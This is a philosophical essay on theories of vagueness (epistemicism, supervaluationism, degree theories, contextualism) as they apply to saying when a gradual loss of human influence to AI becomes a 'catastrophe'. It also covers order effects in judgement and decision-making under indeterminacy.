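"Catastrophe is a matter of degree" can mean that some outcomes are worse than others, or that it is truer to call some outcomes catastrophes than others. Only the second claim, which is about truth, is a theory of vagueness. Nobody disputes the first. An epistemicist can agree that every step makes the future worse and still believe that a single step brings on the catastrophe.

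Late in the 1% series, the outcome can get worse without it becoming truer that a catastrophe has happened. The future is worth 9.9 units after step 230 and 1.8 after step 400, so step 400 is much worse. But the loss exceeds every acceptable threshold at both steps, so it is completely true at both that a catastrophe has happened. Similarly, a man of seven feet is taller than a man of six foot eight, but it is no truer that he is tall.

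The degree of truth also fails to track the loss of value early in the series. It stays at 0 through the first 68 steps, which destroy 49.5 units, more than the next 162 steps put together. Nor does it depend on how much value is at stake, because the thresholds are fractions of the starting value. If the future had been worth 10,000 units at the start, each step would have destroyed a hundred times as much value and the degrees would have been the same.

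### Assigning degrees to the 1% series

One way to assign a degree is to take the share of acceptable thresholds that the loss exceeds. If $d(n)$ is the degree to which a catastrophe has happened at step $n$, and the thresholds run from 50% to 90%, then between steps 69 and 229

$$d(n)=\frac{L(n)-0.5}{0.4},$$

where $L(n)$ is again the fraction of expected value lost. Before step 69 the degree is 0, and from step 230 it is 1.

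| Step | Expected value lost | Degree to which a catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 49.5% | 0 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.33 |
| 120 | 70.1% | 0.50 |
| 150 | 77.9% | 0.70 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| 230 | 90.1% | 1 |

This calculation gives every threshold equal weight, which is an assumption. Nothing in Greaves's discussion implies that 55% is as good a threshold as 75%.

At step 100, "a catastrophe has happened" is true to degree 0.33, but the loss is already 70% of the loss at step 230. The degree therefore does not measure how bad things are relative to a full catastrophe. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, treats a degree of truth as the confidence an all-knowing being would have in the sentence. On that reading, someone who knew everything about the country would be one-third confident at step 100 that a catastrophe had happened. An epistemicist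 would expect such a person to be certain one way or the other.

### Fuzzy logic and the sorites

Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts. If $v(A)$ is the degree of truth of $A$, the usual rules are

$$v(\neg A)=1-v(A),$$

$$v(A\wedge B)=\min\bigl(v(A),v(B)\bigr),$$

$$v(A\vee B)=\max\bigl(v(A),v(B)\bigr),$$

$$v(A\rightarrow B)=\min\bigl(1,\;1-v(A)+v(B)\bigr).$$

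"A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts, and "A or B" is as true as the truer one. Under the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule for "if", "If A then B" is completely true (degree 1) when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the amount by which A is truer than B.

Let $S(n)$ again be the claim that no catastrophe has happened after step $n$, which has a degree of $1-d(n)$. At step 100 its degree is 0.665, and at step 101 it is 0.656. The tolerance premise for this step, "if $S(100)$ then $S(101)$", therefore has a degree of

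$$1-0.665+0.656=0.991.$$

Of the 1,000 tolerance premises, 838 are completely true, and the other 162 are true to a degree of at least 0.987. The premises are so tempting because people mistake the almost true ones for true ones.

The other 162 premises are each true to a degree slightly below 1, and the shortfalls add up. By step 100 they total about 0.33, so $S(100)$ is 0.67. By step 230 they total 1, so the claim that no catastrophe has happened is completely false. We can therefore accept that each step makes almost no difference to whether a catastrophe has happened and still deny the conclusion.

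Whether the sorites argument is valid on this account depends on what validity means when truth has degrees. Keefe (2021) compares several definitions in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*. On one, a valid argument never has a conclusion less true than its least true premise. The sorites is then invalid, but so is the basic inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". At step 100, for example, the premises are true to degrees 0.665 and 0.991, but the conclusion only to degree 0.656. On another definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be completely true whenever its premises are. The sorites is then valid, but we can't use validity to assess reasoning from premises that are less than completely true. Keefe quotes Dorothy Edgington's complaint that this leaves us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness".

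Keefe also objects that the sorites can be stated with just two premises, $S(0)$ and the general claim that no step makes the difference. Under the usual fuzzy rule, a general claim is as true as its least true instance, so this one is true to a degree of almost 0.99. Two premises that are at least nearly true then lead to a completely false conclusion, which suggests we can't trust even short arguments. A degree theorist can reply that the argument uses the general premise a thousand times, with a possible loss of truth each time. This seems right, but it means we have to look at how a proof works, not only at its premises, to judge how far to trust its conclusion.

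### Edgington: degrees that behave like probabilities

Edgington's *Vagueness by degrees* (1997) develops a theory in which degrees follow the rules of probability. Keefe explains it by comparing it with the preface paradox. A careful author believes every sentence in her book, but writes in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. This is reasonable if she is slightly less than certain of each sentence, because the small doubts add up. Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total improbability of its premises. A valid argument with ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, can therefore have a conclusion with a probability of 0.

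Edgington applies the same structure to vagueness. She calls degrees of closeness to clear truth "verities". The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A, which is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true.

Shares of precisifications follow the same rules, and Edgington uses them as an aid to understanding verities. Suppose we decide to count step 150 as catastrophic. The threshold must then be between 50% and 77.9%, and about 48% of the thresholds in that range are below the loss at step 100. So the conditional verity of "step 100 is catastrophic" given "step 150 is catastrophic" is about 0.48. The conditional verity of "step 150 is catastrophic" given "step 100 is catastrophic" is 1, because any threshold that makes step 100 catastrophic also makes step 150 catastrophic.

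This gives more sensible results for combinations of borderline claims. Because the loss only grows, "Step 100 is catastrophic and step 150 is not" should have a verity of 0, and it does, whereas the minimum rule gives it a degree of 0.30.

The sorites fails in much the same way as before. The premise "It is not the case that step 100 is safe and step 101 is not" has a verity of 0.991, which is 0.009 short of 1. The shortfalls of all such premises add up to 1, so the conclusion can have a verity of 0 even though the argument is valid. The general premise that no step makes the difference has a verity of 0, because every precisification has a step that does. People still find this premise compelling, but that can't be because it is nearly true.

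Edgington answers that the long version, with a separate premise for each step, is the basic one, and that we should understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe finds this implausible because we never examine most of the instances. She has never thought about the 237th man in a series of 4,000 men of decreasing height, yet she believes that if he is tall then so is the next man, because the difference between them is too small to matter. That is a reason to believe the general premise directly. Likewise, people don't study the port authority's rulings before deciding that one institution can't make the difference.

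According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edgington also keeps the principle that every statement is either true or false. Verities are an additional measure, and she denies that they are degrees of truth. Keefe asks why the conclusion of the sorites is false if what decreases along the series isn't truth. *Verities and truth-values* rejects Edgington's suggestion that verities and ordinary truth values are two compatible descriptions of the same thing, on the grounds that ordinary semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities and truth values are related.

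### Smith: small differences should make small differences

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that degrees of truth follow from what vagueness is. In his view, a word is vague if it is almost equally true of any two cases that are very similar in the relevant respects. Neighbouring steps in the 1% series meet this condition, because their degrees never differ by more than 0.0125. Epistemicism doesn't meet it, because the claim that a catastrophe has happened jumps from false to true in one step. Supervaluationism has the same kind of jump within each precisification.

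Smith uses the fuzzy rules for "not", "and" and "or" but has a different rule for "if". He treats "if A then B" as meaning "not A, or B", so its degree is

$$\max\bigl(1-v(A),\;v(B)\bigr).$$

At step 100, the tolerance premise then has a degree of only 0.66, compared with 0.991 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The premise that leads from step 119 to step 120 has a degree of 0.498.

The figure of 0.498 matters because Smith defines an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever all its premises are more than 0.5 true. In an ordinary formal language, the arguments that meet this definition are exactly the classically valid ones. The sorites is therefore valid, but its conclusion can be false because the premise about steps 119 and 120 is less than 0.5 true.

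This preserves logic but gives up the most attractive part of the fuzzy account. As Keefe points out, Smith can't explain why the tolerance premises seem true by saying that they are nearly true, because some are only about half true. She also objects that his definition lets us reason from nearly true premises to a conclusion that is barely more than half true. For example, "a catastrophe has happened at step 120 or it hasn't" follows from any premise in classical logic, but is true only to degree 0.502.

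The table compares the theories, with Edgington's verities calculated as shares of precisifications.

| Claim | Łukasiewicz | Edgington | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe has happened at step 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| At step 100 it is a catastrophe and it is not | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| At step 100 it is a catastrophe or it is not | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Steps 119 and 120 are not "safe, then catastrophic" | 0.50 | 0.992 | 0.50 |
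| No step in the series makes the difference, stated with "if" | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, argue that Smith doesn't need so many degrees. They would give all the borderline steps, 69 to 229, a single value, "both true and false". Step 68 is then plainly false and step 69 is both, so the two share falsity and there is no jump. Smith replies that nothing can be very close to both truth and falsity, because those are so far apart. Cobreros and colleagues compare the middle value to grey, meaning the whole range of shades between black and white, a range that comes very close to both.

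Cobreros and colleagues also suggest a more practical reading, on which a case has the middle value if competent speakers could answer either way. Most people would then usually give the same answer for the last plainly false case and the first borderline one. Three values may be enough to avoid a jump, but they again give steps 70 and 229 the same status. Cobreros and colleagues accept that people might call one borderline case a catastrophe much more often than another, but they see no need to turn those proportions into truth values.

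### What makes 0.33 the right number?

Fermüller (2010), reviewing Smith's book, observes that philosophers had almost universally rejected theories of vagueness based on fuzzy logic. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) describes false precision as perhaps the main objection to them. People's use of "catastrophe" does not seem exact enough to make "a catastrophe has happened" true to degree 0.33 rather than 0.34 at step 100.

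The degrees in the example depend heavily on what we choose to weight evenly. The example gives equal weight to every threshold, but we could just as well give equal weight to each of the 162 steps that might be the onset. The degree at step 100 would then be 32 out of 162, or 0.20, and the halfway point would move from step 120 to step 149. Nothing in the meaning of "catastrophe" favours either weighting.

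According to Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, Smith replies that no single assignment of degrees is correct. Language has many acceptable interpretations, and each assigns its own degrees. The degree at step 100 might be 0.33 on one interpretation and 0.20 on another, with no fact about which is right. This combines fuzzy logic with something like supervaluationism, and a critic might ask why we need degrees if we already have many interpretations. Smith answers that interpretations with exact cutoffs all contain jumps, whereas the degrees in his interpretations change smoothly.

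Another response is to treat the numbers as a record of comparisons. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness (2013)* takes this approach within Łukasiewicz logic, where it reads an assertion of "if A then B" as an assertion that A is at most as true as B. "If step 100 is catastrophic, so is step 150" then holds under either weighting, because both make the claim that a catastrophe has happened truer at step 150. This approach would preserve many of the comparisons people care about in the same way, but it would not preserve "nearly true", because an ordering does not show how far apart two degrees of truth are.

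Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say where the numbers for verities come from. They propose that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another, and use a spatial model of concepts to explain why the numbers would behave like probabilities. If they are right, the degree at step 100 would depend on how "catastrophe" relates to neighbouring concepts, such as "setback". We could then investigate those relations, though the proposal wouldn't show that an ordinary word applies to a degree that is exact to two decimal places.

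### Half-true contradictions

Under the minimum rule, "it is a catastrophe and it is not" is true to degree 0.33 at step 100 and almost 0.50 at step 120. *True, Truer, Truest* (Weatherson 2005) quotes Williamson's objection to results like this. At some point while a man is waking up, it should be half true that he is awake and half true that he isn't, so the rule makes it half true that he is awake and not awake. Williamson asks how an explicit contradiction could have any degree of truth except 0.

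The fuzzy rule predicts the hump-shaped ratings in the experiment with circles and squares, and it can make "tall and not tall", which some students accepted of the man of middling height, partly true. But the rule never makes a contradiction more than half true, and most of the students in the experiment with circles and squares agreed strongly with one for at least one pair. The rule also never makes "A and B" truer than A or B alone, yet some of the students who accepted "tall and not tall" rejected both "tall" and "not tall". The experiments are at least as hard to reconcile with Edgington's theory, which gives all such contradictions a verity of 0.

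No rule for "and" that uses only the degrees of the two halves can solve the problem. Some fuzzy theories multiply the degrees, which reduces the contradiction at step 100 to 0.22. But "it is a catastrophe and it is a catastrophe" then has a degree of 0.11, although it only repeats a claim with a degree of 0.33. When a claim is exactly half true, so is its negation, so any rule that uses only degrees must give "A and A" the same degree as "A and not A". Edgington avoids this because her rule also depends on how the two halves are related.

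Weatherson also objects to the Łukasiewicz theory's account of the sorites itself. We can state a tolerance premise without "if", as "it is not the case that step 119 is safe and step 120 is catastrophic". This seems at least as compelling as the version with "if", and he thinks it is the reason we believe that version. But the fuzzy rules give it a degree of truth of about 0.50, so the theory explains why we accept the version with "if" but not the more basic premise.

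He prefers Fine's suggestion that people tend to hear "A" as "definitely A". They would then confuse the premise about steps 119 and 120 with the weaker claim that it is not the case both that step 119 is definitely safe and that step 120 is definitely catastrophic. The weaker claim is true because both steps are borderline. This explanation doesn't use degrees, so supervaluationists and epistemicists can adopt it too.

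Williams makes a related objection to Smith, who holds that our confidence in a sentence should match its expected degree of truth. On this view, if we know that a claim is half true, we should be 50% confident that it is both true and not true. But that is a contradiction in Smith's own logic, and ordinarily we should completely reject contradictions. Smith can avoid inconsistency only by denying that his logic determines what we should believe. Williams instead recommends degrees based on precisifications, which keep the gradual change in simple sentences and give every contradiction a degree of 0. This seems the better choice for "catastrophe", since many of the claims we want to make relate one step to another.

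### Cases that no scale can rank

If degrees of truth are numbers, then of any two claims, either one is truer or they are equally true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, for which we may be unable to say that either is redder.

The two countries that hand over their economy and their politics in opposite orders raise the same problem. Suppose again that losing more than 60% of overall influence is a catastrophe, and that the acceptable weights for the economy are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. At step 100, only the first country is in a catastrophe on a quarter of these weights, and only the second is on another quarter. The claim that a catastrophe has happened therefore has a degree of 0.25 in each. If the first country takes one more step, its degree rises to 0.26, so by these numbers the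 claim is now truer there than in the second country. But a quarter of the weights still imply that only the second country is in a catastrophe, so it is hard to believe that one extra step settles where the claim is truer.

Smith could answer that some acceptable interpretations rank the first country higher and others the second, so the comparison is unsettled. Weatherson drops the numbers and keeps only the relation "truer than", which need not rank every pair of claims. As a rough guide, one claim is truer than another if it is true on every precisification that makes the other true, and on some others too. It is then truer at step 150 than at step 100 that a catastrophe has happened, but neither of the claims about the two countries is truer than the other. His theory also makes all contradictions completely false and keeps classical logic.

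Weatherson's theory rules out many comparisons that seem easy. Suppose that France is barely a borderline case of a hexagon, and George Washington was very nearly a clear case of an honest man. Most people would say that "Washington was honest" is truer than "France is hexagonal". But the ways of making "honest" exact have nothing to do with the ways of making "hexagonal" exact, so the theory can't rank the two sentences. Weatherson accepts this and thinks we should give up the intuition that we can rank them. He also has no way to define "almost true". He can say that it is truer at step 229 than at step 70 that a catastrophe has happened, but not that it is almost true at step 229.

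## Where the borderline range begins, and what happens when each step is judged in turn

Supervaluationists and degree theorists want to avoid a single fatal step. In the 1% series, though, their theories seem to imply two exact boundaries instead of one. The borderline range begins between steps 68 and 69 and ends between steps 229 and 230. The claim that one small step turns safety into a borderline case is as hard to believe as the claim that one small step turns safety into catastrophe.

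Both boundaries come from Greaves's figures of 50% and 90%, but she doesn't establish that these are the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds. If 45% is also reasonable, the borderline range begins at step 60. If 95% is also reasonable, the range ends at step 298.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

A word whose borderline range has exact ends may not be vague. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, observes that a word could have borderline cases even if we knew exactly which cases they were. Fine's invented word "nice", for example, applies to 16 and leaves 15 undecided, so nobody is tempted to think that subtracting one from a nice number always gives another nice number. We are tempted to reason this way about "tall" or "catastrophe", and a gap between the clear cases doesn't explain why.

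Most vague words also have higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about where the borderline range begins and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, the borderline between day and night. We are as unsure when twilight begins as when night begins, so "borderline" seems to have borderline cases too.

We could represent this in the 1% series by letting the lower limit for acceptable thresholds be anything from 45% to 55%. Steps 60 to 79 would then be borderline cases of "borderline". But 45% and 55% are exact figures, so this new range begins at exactly step 60, and we would need a third range to make its boundaries vague.

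Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Diana Raffman finds it telling that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people rarely say "know that they know" either, because the phrase is confusing, though it makes sense. Crispin Wright goes further than Raffman and concludes that there are no definite borderline cases. Raffman has some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If so, no step is the first that everyone must call borderline. But there would still seem to be a first step about which competent speakers may disagree, and that step is no easier to locate.

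Roy Sorensen argues that the word "vague" is itself vague. We can adapt his argument with a series of invented words. Let "$m$-catastrophic" apply to every step after step $m$ and to any other catastrophic step. When $m$ is 300, the word is as vague as "catastrophic", but when $m$ is 0 it is exact, because it applies to every step except step 0. If we lower $m$ from 300 to 0 one step at a time, the vagueness ends at some point, but it is unclear where.

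*Higher-Order Vagueness and the Vagueness of ‘Vague’* (2003) reports that Dominic Hyde used Sorensen's result to argue that all vague words must have higher-order vagueness, and it agrees with Michael Tye's objection that this conclusion is too strong. The invented words suggest another problem, because "$m$-catastrophic" becomes exact when $m$ falls below the first borderline step, and it is unclear where this happens only if it is already unclear where the borderline range begins.

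### Does any theory avoid an exact point?

Epistemicists don't try to say where the borderline range begins. They think there are exact limits to what people can know, but that no one can know where those limits are. This follows from the margin for error that knowledge requires, because knowing that we know something requires a second margin on top of the first.

The wide margin that epistemicists seem to need has a strange result. If the onset is step 150 and the margin is 80 steps, people can know that a step is safe only up to step 69. To know that they know it, they would need the step 160 places later to be safe too, and no step comes that long before the onset. So even at step 0, when people still control everything, nobody could know that they knew that no catastrophe had happened. An epistemicist might say that the second margin is much narrower because it concerns the limits of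 knowledge instead of the meaning of "catastrophe", but would have to explain why that makes it narrower.

Supervaluationists such as Keefe say that "acceptable precisification" is vague too, so it may be unsettled whether 49% is an acceptable threshold, and therefore whether step 68 is borderline. This seems to describe accurately how people use the word, but it is difficult to keep every boundary unsettled at once.

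Let $D^{k}$ stand for "definitely" repeated $k$ times. A supervaluationist who wants no exact boundary at any level will accept, for every $k$ and $n$,

$$D^{k+1}S(n)\rightarrow\neg D\neg D^{k}S(n+1).$$

When $k$ is 0, this means that if step $n$ is definitely safe, the next step is not definitely unsafe. Higher values of $k$ make the same claim about "definitely safe", "definitely definitely safe" and so on. Most supervaluationists also let us infer "definitely A" from "A". In a series of 1,000 steps, these two principles lead to a contradiction:

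1. Step 1,000 is not safe, so it is definitely not safe.
2. Step 999 is therefore not definitely safe, so it is definitely not definitely safe.
3. Step 998 is therefore not definitely definitely safe.
4. After 1,000 such inferences, step 0 is not safe with 1,000 "definitely"s in front.
5. But step 0 is safe, so it is definitely safe, definitely definitely safe, and so on for as many "definitely"s as we like.

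Graff published an argument of this kind in 2003. One way to block it is to use Varzi's local definition of validity, on which "definitely A" does not follow from "A", so the argument fails at its first inference. We could still accept that step 1,000 is definitely unsafe, since it is a clear case, but we could no longer automatically add another "definitely" at each stage.

There may still be an exact point. Some steps, such as step 0, are safe no matter how many times we add "definitely", and ordinary logic implies that there is a last such step. A supervaluationist can say it is unsettled which step is last, but this is harder to believe than the same claim about the onset, because these steps are supposed to be free of doubt at every level.

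Degree theorists have a similar problem. The claim that a catastrophe has happened is completely false at step 68 and true to degree 0.0004 at step 69. This boundary is easier to accept than one between truth and falsity because almost nothing changes there, but it still separates claims that are completely false from claims that are not. A curve that approaches 0 without reaching it would remove the boundary, but then it would be very slightly true at step 0 that AI had already caused a catastrophe.

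A degree theorist can instead treat the numbers as a model and say that the exact starting point at step 69 is a feature of the model, not of the word. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the word itself behaves near step 69. Smith proposes allowing several assignments of degrees, but the question of which assignments are acceptable is as vague as the question of which thresholds are.

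None of these replies clearly eliminates exact points, so higher-order vagueness removes much of the advantage that the other theories seemed to have over epistemicism. It is still a weaker argument for epistemicism than it first appears, because epistemicism has exact points at every level too.

### The forced march

Unlike someone who thinks about the series in general, a reviewer who has to answer a question about every step can't leave the boundaries unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "forced march sorites" for this version of the paradox, in which a competent speaker goes through the cases in order and judges each one.

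Suppose we ask a reviewer at each step of the 1% series whether a catastrophe has happened. She says no at step 0. If she never changes her answer, she will still say no at step 1,000, when almost none of the future's value is left. So she has to change her answer at some step, even though that step looks almost exactly like the one before.

Someone judging each step in turn can't avoid an exact switch in her answers by saying "it's borderline" or refusing to answer, because there will be a first step at which she does that. But the switch does not prove that "catastrophe" has an exact cutoff. She might switch at step 120 on Monday and at step 140 on Tuesday without the word changing its meaning or either answer being a mistake.

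The theories of vagueness explain little about why someone judging each step in turn switches her answer where she does. They also don't easily explain why, at every step, it seems so clear that the boundary isn't there. Graff thinks that even if Williamson is right about why we can't know where a boundary is, he hasn't explained why we believe of each point that the boundary is somewhere else.

### A boundary that moves when we look for it

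Contextualists explain this by the context in which people judge. Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, considers 50 coloured patches that run from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. Two neighbouring patches both look red when we judge them as a pair, but we can put them in different categories when we judge them singly. On this account, the tolerance premise seems true because we always test it on pairs, while the forced march requires single judgements, which allow us to switch categories from one patch to the next.

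Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, develops a related view, noting that people apply vague words by different standards on different occasions. A casting agent who needs someone to play the completely hairless actor Yul Brynner might tell a man with a little hair that he isn't bald. The next day, when casting the role of Mikhail Gorbachev, the agent might truthfully tell the same man that he is bald.

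This freedom has limits. A standard for "tall" must classify clear cases correctly, and anyone taller than a tall person must also be tall. Graff adds that if two things are very similar and we are actively attending to their similarity, a vague word can't apply to one and not the other. The boundary therefore "can never be where we are looking", as Graff puts it. When we ask whether it lies between steps 119 and 120, we attend to their similarity, and so both fall on the same side.

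She illustrates this with an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange paintings in another. The collector receives a painting that shades from red to orange and decides to cut it in two. If she cuts without thinking, she can hang the halves in different rooms and truly say that one room contains only red and the other only orange. If she studies each possible cut, the colours on either side will look too similar to separate. A historian of the 1% series might likewise divide it into two volumes, "Before the catastrophe" and "After the catastrophe", and both titles would be accurate, though she could not justify the exact point where she divided the series.

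Graff explains the role of attention in terms of our interests. Two amounts of coffee are the same for present purposes if telling them apart would take more effort than it was worth, so someone making a pot ignores a few spilled grains. On her analysis, "expensive" means roughly "costs significantly more than is typical", and whether a difference is significant depends partly on what people care about. By analogy, a catastrophic loss would be one significantly greater than some norm. She develops the analysis only for adjectives, and thinks nouns would need separate treatment.

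Graff's norms are not simply averages. If an accident killed all the tall basketball players, the tallest survivor would not automatically become tall for a basketball player. Similarly, large losses of human influence would not stop being catastrophic just because they had become common and people had gotten used to them.

It is less clear whose interests matter, and Graff mostly sets that question aside. If the reviewer's interests matter, an office that wants to save time could treat more steps as the same than the people who depend on its decisions would. This could affect the answer at step 150, but it could not make step 1,000 count as safe, because the standard must still fit the clear cases.

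Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both forms of the view. Some contextualists think that a vague word's content changes during the series. Against them, Stanley points to sentences that leave out repeated words. In "Anna works here, and Ben does too", both halves are about the same place. We can state the sorites in the same way: "If step 119 is safe, then step 120 is too, and if step 120 is, then step 121 is too." If "safe" has to keep its content throughout, a change of content can't explain why the argument seems convincing. Graff's view avoids this objection because the word's content stays the same, and only the cases it applies to change with our interests. Stanley criticises her version for that dependence on interests, which she defended in a later paper.

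Contextualism doesn't remove the exact point either. Graff accepts classical logic and believes that at any moment there is a last safe step somewhere outside our attention. If we attended to all 1,000 pairs at once, there would be no place left for the boundary, but she thinks we can't. Supervaluationists can adopt much of her account by applying her rule about salient similarity to each precisification, so it works best as an addition to the other theories.

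Raffman later moved away from explaining vagueness by context. In her 2014 book *Unruly Words*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that a vague word has several permissible ways of applying it even when the context is fixed. On this view, two reviewers who switch at different steps, one at 120 and the other at 140, can both be using "catastrophe" correctly.

### Which way do people switch?

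People who judge a series in order might keep their first answer as long as they can, because each case looks like the one before it. Psychologists call this hysteresis, the term used above for the benefits office that didn't return to its clerks when prices recovered. *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization* (Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley, 2013) tested whether it happens with colours.

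In two studies, researchers asked people to categorise coloured squares from the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. In one task, participants chose between two colour names, and in another they answered yes or no to a single name. The researchers compared where people switched answers when they went through the shades in opposite directions.

They found that people gave up their starting category early. They call this effect enhanced contrast, and it is the reverse of hysteresis. People who began with green switched to "blue" at a greener shade than the one at which people who began with blue switched to "green". The effect did not appear when participants matched colours instead of naming them, which suggests that it comes from how people apply the words and not just from how they see the squares.

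Egré and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing strict from tolerant uses of a word. A borderline shade is not green in the strict sense, but it is blue in the tolerant sense. Someone who has just seen clear greens can therefore switch to "blue" when they reach it, and someone coming from clear blues can switch to "green". This fits the idea that borderline cases permit both answers, but an epistemicist could also accept that people's guesses depend on what they have just seen.

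The direction of the effect may depend on the task. Raffman's experiments showed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. The evidence that order influences people's judgements is therefore stronger than the evidence for any general rule about the direction of that influence.

### A yearly review of delegation

A body that reviews AI delegation every year goes through a slow version of the forced march, judging each step in turn. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order of cases affects such reviews, so what follows is inferred from the colour studies, which involved a very different kind of judgement. People in those studies saw simple squares close together in time. A review body would have a year between cases, new members, written records, and perhaps a reason to prefer one answer.

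Suppose the body is unsure about steps 130 to 170 of the 1% series. If its members behaved like the participants in the study by Egré and colleagues, they would give up "safe" early and might report a catastrophe at step 130. A second panel that read the same files backwards from step 1,000 would give up "catastrophe" early and might start to say "safe" at step 170. The two panels would then disagree about step 150 despite having the same information. With hysteresis, they would still disagree, but the yearly body would call step 150 "safe".

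Enhanced contrast would make gradual disempowerment somewhat easier to notice, and hysteresis would make it harder. A body that gives a verdict each year has particular reasons to expect hysteresis. Unlike someone naming colours, it would have to explain a changed verdict even though very little had changed since the previous year.

Which files the body is given to compare could matter as much as the order. Raffman's account suggests that members who see this year's file beside last year's will put both years in the same category, but they may not if they see this year's file alone. Seeing it beside the file from step 0 would draw their attention to a large difference instead of a small one. The office with a moving baseline failed to report a catastrophe because of its formula, but a body without a formula could fail for a similar reason if it only compared neighbouring years.

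Researchers could test this by giving several panels the same invented country files in forward, reverse or shuffled order, with or without the previous year's file for comparison. Differences between the panels' verdicts would show at which steps order and comparison affect the answer, but not which panel was right.

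## Deciding on the next step under each theory

Suppose a minister has to decide at step 100 of the 1% series whether to take step 101. The future has already lost 63.4% of its expected value, and a loss of that size is a catastrophe on a third (0.33) of the thresholds between 50% and 90%. Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists can all use that figure, but they mean different things by it, which affects what the minister should believe about step 101 and, in some cases, what she should do.

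### Three readings of 0.33

An epistemicist who spreads her confidence evenly over the thresholds assigns a probability of 0.33 to the onset having passed by step 100. After step 101 the probability is 0.344, so the chance that step 101 is the onset is about 0.9%. If she learned that the onset had not passed by step 100, that chance would rise to about 1.4%.

For a supervaluationist, 0.33 is the share of precisifications on which a catastrophe has happened, and it doesn't measure anyone's ignorance.

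For a degree theorist, 0.33 is how true it is that a catastrophe has happened, not the probability that one has. It is like knowing that a glass is a third full, which leaves nothing more to find out, whereas if the glass had a one-in-three chance of being full, we could still check whether it was.

### When only the size of the loss matters

For many decisions, the minister will get the same answer whichever theory of vagueness she accepts. Step 101 reduces the value of the future from 36.60 units to 36.24, a loss of 0.37. She should take the step if its benefits are worth more than 0.37 units, and otherwise she shouldn't. She can work this out without asking whether a catastrophe has happened.

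Adding a penalty for crossing the onset would be a mistake, because it would count the same harm twice. A catastrophe in this series consists of the losses of value that add up to it, and the minister has already counted those. If an epistemicist treated crossing the onset as an extra harm of 50 units, a 0.9% chance of that harm would add 0.46 units to the expected loss from step 101, which is more than the step's own loss.

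This argument seems right if the minister knows the size of each loss and nothing else matters to her choice, but either assumption could be false.

Sometimes a duty depends on the label, as with the treaty that takes effect once a catastrophe has happened. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes someone who told Mary at a party that he would vote for her as party president, and then learns that Fred has much better policies. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so it is borderline whether he made a promise. He can know precisely how much better Fred's policies are and still not know what he ought to do. Williams points out that even if morality itself contained only exact words, vagueness would still get in, because people make promises, laws and contracts in ordinary language.

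The value of an outcome can also be indeterminate. Williams gives the example of a person deciding whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a charity for homeless people. She may know exactly how much each charity would achieve with them, yet there may be no fact about how much art is worth as much as sparing someone a night of sleeping rough. A similar problem arises with the two countries that gave up their economy and their politics in opposite orders. If some acceptable ways of weighing political against economic influence put the loss from step 101 at 0.2 units and others put it at 0.6, then a benefit of 0.4 units outweighs the loss only on the first set of weightings.

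A small improvement would break a tie, but it doesn't settle such a choice. Williams draws this contrast in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, following the philosopher Ruth Chang. If two credit cards are equally good for making a donation, and one company offers to add 0.5%, the donor should use that card. But 0.5% more for the arts charity leaves the choice between the charities as hard as it was. In the same way, raising the benefit of step 101 from 0.40 units to 0.41 wouldn't make the minister's decision any easier.

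### A person who may or may not survive

*Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013) develops a theory for these cases from a story about survival. A man called Alpha enters the Cabinet, a machine borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, which scrambles his mind and body just enough that there is no fact about whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up about 100 dollars now. If Alpha refuses, he can spend the 100 dollars on a last party.

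Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. Williams assigns a value of −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for the riches and 10 for the party.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

A second machine has a 50% chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and a 50% chance of destroying him and producing someone else. For this machine, investing has an expected value of 0 and rejecting has an expected value of −40, so Alpha should invest. The Cabinet has the same four payoffs, but Alpha has no probabilities for weighting the columns, because he already knows all the facts and they don't determine which column he is in.

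Williams imagines repeating the offer many times, wiping Alpha's memory in between and sometimes changing the size of the prize. Four patterns could emerge:

- Alpha always invests, however small the prize.
- Alpha always rejects, however large the prize.
- Alpha rejects prizes below a certain size and invests for larger ones.
- Alpha chooses differently on different occasions, even when the prize is the same.

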